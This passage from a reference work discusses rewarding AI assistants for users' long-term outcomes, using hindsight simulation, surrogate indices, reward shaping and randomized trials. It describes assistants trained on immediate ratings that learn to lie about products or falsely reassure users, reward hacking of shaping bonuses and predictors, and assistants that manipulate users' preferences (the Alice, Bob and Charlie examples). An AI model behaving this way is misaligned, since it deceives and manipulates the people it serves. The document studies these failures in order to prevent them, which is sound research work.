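foresight value = average of EU(s), with s drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation

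hindsight value = average of EU(s), with s drawn from a separate world model

Here s is the state of the world, and EU(s) is the benefit the person can expect from what they do next in that state. The world model is a language model that predicts consequences. An immediate rating reflects foresight value because the person has to guess how things will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that guess.

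Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on offer has it. Liang and colleagues count buying nothing as 0, buying an unsuitable set as −1 and buying the cheapest suitable one as 1. If the assistant falsely says that the cheapest set has 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure of this, the lie's foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so training on immediate ratings would favor the lie. In hindsight the lie is worth −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

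For this to work, the world model must predict the outcome of a purchase from only the choice and the facts, not the conversation. Otherwise, the assistant's claim might distort the prediction too. Without the conversation as input, the assistant can't earn a higher reward by raising false hopes, even if the world model is inaccurate, because the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant told the shopper.

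Liang and colleagues also work out how far ahead a judge has to look. If the judge sees N steps of consequences, the later ones can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much each further step counts. With daily steps and γ = 0.9, looking 30 days ahead cuts this limit from 9 times the range of daily rewards to about 0.4 times. With γ = 0.99, which gives the distant future much more weight, it falls only from 99 times to 73. A month of hindsight could settle a question about a television, but perhaps not one about whether to leave a partner.

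In the training experiments, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the simulated user and the world model. Training a small Llama model on immediate feedback raised its average satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to simulated shoppers fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback, given after the consequences were simulated, led to a satisfaction rating of only 0.41 but a benefit of 0.18. When the small model simulated the consequences itself, less accurately, the benefit was still positive, at 0.12.

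Liang and colleagues then tested two models on 200 people. Each participant needed an item with a particular feature, asked a chatbot about the options and decided whether to buy. The chatbot's replies had been generated in advance by a model trained either on immediate feedback (RLHF) or with hindsight (RLHS). Participants rated the service once before buyers learned whether their item had the feature, and again afterward. Buyers then chose to keep or return the item, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

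| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The models' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the model that served people better. After participants learned the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point. This is good evidence that asking people later can reveal harm that doesn't show up in immediate ratings.

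### From shopping to emotional discomfort

It is less clear whether the method would teach an assistant to say unwelcome things about someone's life. The closest parallel is false reassurance. An assistant can earn a good rating by telling a shopper that a television has 8K or telling the worried user that the partner is just busy, because both answers make the future look better than it will be. If the partner is pulling away, a judge who saw a simulation of the next two months would probably rate the reassurance lower.

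But real people rated the honest shopping assistant only 0.05 points lower at first, whereas people in the experiments on AI advice clearly preferred agreement to challenge. The shopping study therefore doesn't show what happens when people dislike the better reply, or whether that dislike fades. The task took about five minutes, too little time for anyone to go from resenting advice to being grateful for it.

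Shoppers also had an unusually clear result to judge, because the item either had the required feature or didn't, and the requirement stayed the same. But if the worried user talks to the partner and they break up, nobody can check whether that was the right outcome. The user may also want different things from a relationship by then, perhaps because of what the assistant said.

Liang and colleagues also define benefit differently, counting only what happens after the conversation. Ten minutes of kindness on a terrible day would count for nothing unless it changed something later, although most people would consider the relief worth having. A developer could add the user's feelings during the conversation to the reward, but would then have to decide how to weigh comfort now against a better month later.

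Ratings given in hindsight can also miss what the assistant left out. Buyers learned only about the item they had chosen, and Liang and colleagues show a case in which a model trained this way recommended one suitable product and did not mention the others. An assistant could similarly suggest one reasonable way to cope with the worry and never mention the repeated checking. The user could not know what a franker conversation might have led to. Liang and colleagues got better results when the judge saw the facts about every option, but no such list of facts exists for a relationship.

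The world model is the most serious problem. Its errors don't reward the assistant for raising false hopes, but they can still affect what it recommends. If the world model predicts that honest talks between partners usually go well, an assistant trained on those predictions will learn to recommend such talks to everyone, including people whose partners are violent. It would earn high hindsight ratings throughout training because the simulated talks would go well. To find the error, a developer would have to compare the predictions with what happened to real people.

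## Rewards based on how people fare later

Developers can check predictions against what happened to real people only by asking those people later. Anderson and colleagues propose that developers send consenting users a few questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate assistants, and would train on them only after researchers had shown that the questions measure what they should.

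Denton and colleagues explain why developers seldom have such evidence. Diaries and panel studies, which follow the same people for months, are hard to run on the scale of model training. Users' lives also change for many reasons besides the assistant, so it's hard to trace a later result to a particular model behavior. Successful studies usually come too late to influence how developers build the model. Denton and colleagues want the field to turn long-term findings into training objectives, and Anderson and colleagues suggest what some of those objectives could look like.

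### From single replies to whole histories

The easiest suggestion to carry out is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being. A judge could check whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty instead of settling the question too early, invites them to consider another person's perspective, and separates emotional support from endorsement. "They're probably just busy" would score badly on the first feature, while "you can't know yet, and waiting is hard" would score well. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would still have to validate these markers against outcomes that matter. Until then, a developer who rewards them is relying on a theory, as with the clinical scales.

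A value model is another option, though it takes more resources. It predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out based on the conversation so far. If the prediction rises sharply after the sixth reply, that reply may be the one that helped.

Comparing whole trajectories would take the most resources of any option. For the user who worries about a partner's messages, a trajectory might be a month of conversations and how the user felt at the end. Training would favor histories that end in clarity over those that end in "I wish I'd seen it sooner." Nobody would have to work out which reply made the difference. However, the two histories would usually come from different people, and one of them may have had a kinder partner. A developer would need many comparisons, and random assignment, to learn much about the assistant from which histories were preferred.

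### Giving earlier replies their share of the credit

A result that arrives a month later doesn't show which of fifty replies led to it. Developers could add a small bonus for each promising step, but the assistant may then learn to collect bonuses instead of achieving the result. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Similarly, an assistant that gets a bonus for every question about the partner's perspective could learn to keep asking such questions even when they don't help. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that repeated bonuses can favor longer runs, which here would mean longer conversations.

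Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus avoids this problem. It uses a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising a situation s is. For moving from situation s to the next situation s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ again sets how much the future counts. This method is called potential-based shaping. When γ is 1, the potentials in the middle of the conversation cancel, and the bonuses add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If developers set the potential at the end to zero, the total depends only on how the conversation began. The bonuses therefore can't change which way of behaving earns the most, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds even when the potential is wrong.

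Suppose a value model predicts a result of 0.4 for the worried user at the start, 0.3 after the assistant mentions the repeated checking, and 0.5 once the user has thought about it. The bonuses are −0.1, +0.2 and −0.5, the last because the potential drops to zero at the end. A month later, the follow-up survey gives an actual result of 0.6, so the total reward is 0.2. If the value model had predicted too low a result after the challenge, 0.1 instead of 0.3, the first two bonuses would have been −0.3 and +0.4, and the total would still be 0.2.

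The assistant loses some reward when the user first reacts badly and regains it when the conversation improves. Without shaping, the assistant would get no feedback until the survey.

Anderson and colleagues stress that shaping helps assign credit but doesn't define a good result. Shaping also still requires the result to be measured. If the user never answers the survey and the developer substitutes the final prediction of 0.5, that prediction becomes part of the reward, along with any mistakes the value model made. The assistant can then learn to say things that raise the prediction without helping anyone.

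### Predicting late results from early ones

Waiting six months for every result would make training very slow. Economists face the same difficulty when they evaluate programs meant to change people's careers. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a single prediction of the late one:

surrogate index = average of Y among people with the same S and X

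Here Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of early results (the "surrogates") and X is what researchers knew about people beforehand. Researchers fit the index to data from people whose early and late results are both known, then apply it to a new experiment that has only early results so far.

The simplest version multiplies the treatment's effect on each early result by how strongly that result predicts the late one, then adds the products. Suppose past users who talked to their partner in the first week scored 0.3 higher on some measure six months later, and users scored 0.05 higher for each day per week they went without checking. If a challenging assistant gets an extra 20% of users to talk to their partner and reduces checking by one day a week, the predicted average gain is 0.2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.11.

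Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training program at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site and predicted them from its first six quarters of data, using the other three sites to learn how early results relate to late ones. The predictions came close to the effects that researchers had measured over nine years.

The method depends on three assumptions. The experiment must assign people to treatments without hidden bias, which randomization ensures. The early results must predict the late ones in the same way in both groups of people. The treatment must affect the late results only through the early ones, an assumption called surrogacy.

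An assistant could easily violate surrogacy. A challenge might persuade the user to talk to the partner but also leave the user feeling judged and less willing to confide in anyone. If the early survey asks only about the talk, the index will include the benefit but not the harm. Athey and colleagues mention a similar problem in education, where smaller classes may raise later earnings through skills that test scores don't measure.

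Hidden differences between people can also bias the index. Users who talk to their partners may mostly be in relationships where talking is easy, and pressing everyone else to do the same might not help them as much. In the worst case, early results improve while later ones get worse, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes as the surrogate paradox.

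Athey and colleagues recommend building a "library" of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies. Personal advice would need its own library, because six quarters of employment records can't predict whether someone will be glad they had a difficult conversation.

### What recommender systems learned from retention

For years, companies that recommend videos and posts have been trying to predict long-term effects from short experiments. Many moved from maximizing clicks to maximizing retention, meaning whether people keep using the service.

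*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The participants largely agreed that the short-run and long-run effects of a change seldom go in opposite directions, though they often differ in size. Their experience offers some reassurance about short trials.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. An index built on 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days of data about 95% of the time. But always predicting "no difference" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant effect. Decisions based on the index would have approved only 65% of the changes that the 63-day results supported, but none that those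 results showed to be harmful.

The exceptions are more relevant to challenge, because several of them involve giving people less of what immediately attracts them. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above a comparison group's after three months. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Sigerson and colleagues report that Facebook users who got fewer notifications spent less time on the service at first but more after a year.

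A company that judged these changes after three or four weeks would have reached the wrong conclusion. The workshop participants thought people are more likely to write about surprising results, so such reversals may be rarer than the published cases suggest.

In all these cases, however, the later result was more use of the product. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. For the worried user, returning every few days is part of the problem. If the user talked to their partner and stopped asking, the company would record a lost customer. Denton and colleagues conclude that developers of AI assistants shouldn't treat continued use as the only measure of long-term benefit.

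Sigerson and colleagues also give an example of how a good predictor can fail once someone optimizes for it. A company might find that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start notifying everyone every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before. An assistant trained on the surrogate index described above could similarly push every user to have a talk with their partner during the first week.

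### A proposed design

The following design is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. It applies to users who ask for help with a personal goal over several weeks.

The user first chooses to be challenged and writes down a goal. The worried user might write "check less, and talk to my partner when something bothers me". The assistant explains what kinds of challenge to expect and gives an example. The user helps choose how to measure progress, perhaps by counting the days they spend checking and noting whether they have raised their worries with their partner. They can ask for an evening without challenges, change the goal or leave at any time.

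The developer then randomly assigns these users to different policies for eight weeks. A policy is the assistant's whole way of responding, including when it challenges people and how. One group gets a warm assistant that doesn't go out of its way to challenge them, another gets the same model with only a coaching prompt, and a third gets a model trained to challenge. Everyone has agreed to be challenged, so the results won't just reflect a difference between people who want coaching and people who don't. (The consent form has to say that some will get less of it than they asked for.)

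After one week, eight weeks and six months, a separate research team contacts everyone who started, including those who have stopped using the assistant. The assistant has no access to the questions, the dates or the answers. This fits the advice in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) to treat a model as an intervention and measure its effects on people, as researchers would with a medicine.

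Researchers use these results to train a predictor of how users will be doing at six months. Developers use its predictions to train the next policy, then compare that policy with the old one in a new randomized trial with real follow-up. If predicted outcomes improve but actual outcomes don't, the predictor has failed and the researchers have to rebuild it. RLHS, by contrast, simulates the consequences.

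Sigerson and colleagues point out that learning the predictor's weight for each early measure from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as there are measures. A developer with three trials and ten measures would have to rely partly on ordinary correlations, which have hidden biases. The repeated trials would still show whether the resulting policy helps people despite those biases.

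Immediate ratings remain part of the reward. They quickly reveal replies that are rude, confusing or beside the point, and they give some weight to comfort during the conversation. The total reward is

S + λW

where S is the immediate score, W is the predicted later benefit and λ is the weight on that benefit. Some rules stay outside the sum, such as those against deceiving users or discouraging them from seeking help, so that a large predicted benefit can't excuse breaking them. Anderson and colleagues likewise want explicit limits on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement.

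### How much weight the later benefit needs

In the earlier worked example, raters preferred comfort to challenge 65 to 35, which put challenge 0.62 points behind. Suppose that challenge also improves later results by 0.4 on average. Challenge then earns the higher total reward only if

−0.62 + 0.4λ > 0, so λ > 1.55

At a weight of exactly 1.55, training doesn't change how often the model challenges users. The table shows how other weights would affect a model that starts by challenging users in 30% of its replies.

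| Weight on later benefit (λ) | Total gap in favor of challenge | Challenge at β = 3 | Challenge at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | −0.22 | 18% | 5% |
| 1.55 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 42% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 71% | 99% |

If the reward gives too little weight to how people fare later, training therefore still makes the assistant challenge people less often. With strong optimization, a slightly larger weight can make it challenge them in nearly every reply.

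The gain of 0.4 is also an optimistic assumption. If W is measured in standard deviations, 0.4 is larger than most effects of assistants on people's lives in the experiments described earlier. With a gain of 0.1, λ would have to exceed 6.2, and small errors in the predictor would then strongly affect training.

It would help if the predictor could distinguish situations. Suppose challenging someone leads to a later gain of 0.8 on the tenth identical evening and a later loss of 0.3 on a terrible day. With λ = 2, challenge would lead by 0.98 on the tenth evening and trail by 1.22 on the terrible day. If the predictor can't tell these evenings apart, changing λ won't fix the error.

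Choosing λ is partly an ethical decision, so a developer could let users set it within a range and should at least tell them what the mode optimizes for, as Anderson and colleagues recommend.

### Why single replies are too small to test

The number of people needed in each group of a trial depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

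15.7 / d² people in each group

This comes to about 390 people per group for an effect of 0.2 and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1. Large companies could recruit that many volunteers, though they would need more to allow for people who don't answer the final survey.

Testing individual replies with a randomized trial is impractical. If a policy improves results by 0.2 over eight weeks and the benefit is spread evenly over 50 replies, each reply contributes 0.004. Detecting the effect of a single reply would take nearly a million people per group. Researchers can therefore use a trial to evaluate a policy, but they need the predictor for feedback on particular conversations.

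The choice of measure also matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to how platforms rank content typically shift broad measures, such as general well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would require about 6,280 people per group. One platform found it more practical to target something narrow, such as unwanted contact from strangers. How often the worried user checks is a similarly narrow measure, and a coaching assistant might have a larger effect on it. Researchers would still want to include a broader measure, in case the user checks less but feels worse.

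### People who leave the trial

Challenging assistants will probably lose more users than comforting ones, so counting only the users who stay can make the wrong assistant look better. Suppose 30% of people leave the challenge group and end up 0.2 worse off, while those who stay end up 0.3 better off. In the comfort group, 10% leave with no change and the rest improve by 0.2. The challenge group improves more among those who stay, but when everyone is counted, the comfort group improves more, by an average of 0.18 compared with 0.15.

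| | Challenge | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Share who stay | 70% | 90% |
| Average change among those who stay | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Average change among those who leave | −0.20 | 0 |
| Average change for everyone | +0.15 | +0.18 |

A developer who surveyed only active users would choose the challenging assistant, although the comforting one did slightly more good overall. Training on those surveys would make things worse, because the assistant's score would improve each time it drove away someone it was harming.

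The conclusion depends heavily on how people fare whom researchers will have trouble reaching. If those who left the challenge group had ended up only 0.05 worse off, challenge would have come out ahead, 0.195 to 0.18. Researchers should therefore pay people for answering the surveys whether or not they keep using the assistant. They should also report how the result would change if the people they couldn't reach had done badly.

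### When the assistant changes what people want

A user can be satisfied after six months because their life has improved, or because the assistant has changed what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

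Judging by Alice's final opinion would reward the assistant for changing her mind, but using only her original opinion has problems too. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

Looking further ahead can reveal harm that a short trial misses, such as the distrust that follows clickbait, but it doesn't solve the problem because it also gives the assistant more time to influence people and benefit from having done so. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who would rate his first conspiracy recommendation at −100. That recommendation would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has little to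 gain by converting him if it looks only two steps ahead, but much to gain if it looks further.

The worried user's assistant might learn to say that checking a partner's messages is just a sign of love, and after six months the user would report no regret. A challenging assistant could likewise teach people to describe every upset as growth. Keeping the assistant away from the survey stops it from coaching people on particular questions, but it could still change how they see themselves.

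Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. One is still helpful here. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Nobody can check every set, but developers could run a trial and adopt a new policy only if it beats the comforting assistant by both the goal the user wrote at the start and the user's judgement at the end.

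This rule would withhold reward from an assistant that talks the user out of the goal, because the number of days spent checking wouldn't fall. It would also withhold reward for some good outcomes, such as when a user comes to see that the partner was dishonest and that checking had been reasonable. Researchers should therefore record when users change their goals and compare how often this happens with each assistant. If far more people abandon their goals with one assistant than with another, researchers should try to find out why by reading the conversations of users who allow it.

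### Privacy and people who might be hurt

Following someone for six months means collecting sensitive information, some of it about a partner who never agreed to take part. Anderson and colleagues respond that companies already train on engagement data, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. That's a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't justify collecting more data. The stronger defence is that follow-up can be voluntary and brief. People can answer a question such as "did you raise it with your partner?" without giving the partner's name or the text of any message.

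Some of the protections would require larger trials. Mitchell and colleagues mention local differential privacy, in which a person's device adds random noise to the data before sending it. For example, the device could replace the user's yes-or-no answer with a coin flip half the time, so that nobody could be sure what a particular person had said. This would also halve any measured difference between the groups, so researchers would need about four times as many people, such as 1,570 per group instead of 390.

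A developer might skip the surveys and have a model estimate users' well-being from their messages, but that would be more intrusive and possibly less accurate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a person who doesn't mention a problem may still have it. They also favor dynamic consent, which lets people revisit their permission during a study. A user who was happy to share details at the start may feel differently while going through a break-up.

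An average benefit can also hide serious harm to a few people. If being challenged helped 90% of users by 0.2 and hurt the other 10% by 0.8, the average effect would still be a gain of 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues note that some platforms often find large differences between groups of users, so researchers shouldn't assume that everyone responds the same way.

The first trials should exclude people in crisis and those who may be in danger from a partner, for whom advice to talk to that partner could be terrible. An independent clinician should be able to stop any version that seems to be doing harm. The exclusions would make the trials safer, but developers would have no evidence about the people most likely to be hurt, some of whom will use the finished product. Until developers have better evidence, the assistant should challenge such users less and help them find human support.

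To recognize these situations, the assistant needs to know when each message was sent. Mitchell and colleagues explain that ten mentions of a mental health problem in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while ten mentions over ten weeks may be a warning sign, even though the text could be almost the same length. Anderson and colleagues suggest that when an assistant notices a user repeatedly seeking reassurance, it should slow down, mention the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. If things get worse, it should suggest outside support.

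### The case for and against coaching people

Someone who opposes all this as paternalistic has a serious case that an assistant should answer the user's question honestly and leave the rest of their life alone. The worried user is an adult who asked whether a partner was losing interest and didn't ask to be improved. The assistant's idea of what helps comes from averages over other people and from a company's choice of which results to count. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of well-being differ between cultures, and a measure that rewards open confrontation with a partner would suit some families much better than others. Pressure can also make people resist good advice.

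The best reply is that the comforting assistant isn't neutral either. Its developers chose to reward replies that people like immediately, and users had no say in that choice. People often ask a friend or a coach to hold them to a plan because they expect to waver, and refusing them that help doesn't obviously respect their freedom. When the user wrote the goal and can cancel it, an assistant that reminds them of it on the tenth evening is following their instructions.

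Even when users consent to being challenged, their instructions can conflict. The worried user might ask for challenges on Sunday, then plead for plain reassurance on Thursday night. The proposed design gives priority to Thursday's request, for that evening only, and lets the assistant mention Sunday's goal once. The assistant will sometimes give comfort that the user later regrets. That seems acceptable if it ensures that people can always stop a machine from pushing them, though a user who wants a stricter coach may disagree.

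Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. Some people think such settings are enough and developers needn't change how they train models. Settings are quick to build, easy to explain and reverse, and don't require six-month surveys. In the counselling experiment, one sentence in the prompt improved attunement more than training did, which also supports this view.

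Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained to win approval will keep working against its coaching instructions. Settings also help only the people who use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn the option on, 0.72% did so, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. A coaching mode that people have to find in a menu might reach just as few of them, and most people who try several styles of assistant prefer a flattering one.

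Turning coaching on for everyone would solve low use but give up most of the consent, because many of the 35% may never have noticed the setting. A better compromise is for the assistant to offer coaching when it becomes relevant, such as after the fifth question about the partner's messages, and to drop the subject if the user declines.

Testing whether training adds anything to a good prompt is easier than settling the argument about paternalism. The trial does this by including a group whose model gets only a coaching prompt. If people in that group do as well after six months as those with the specially trained model, the developer can keep the prompt and save the cost of training on later results.
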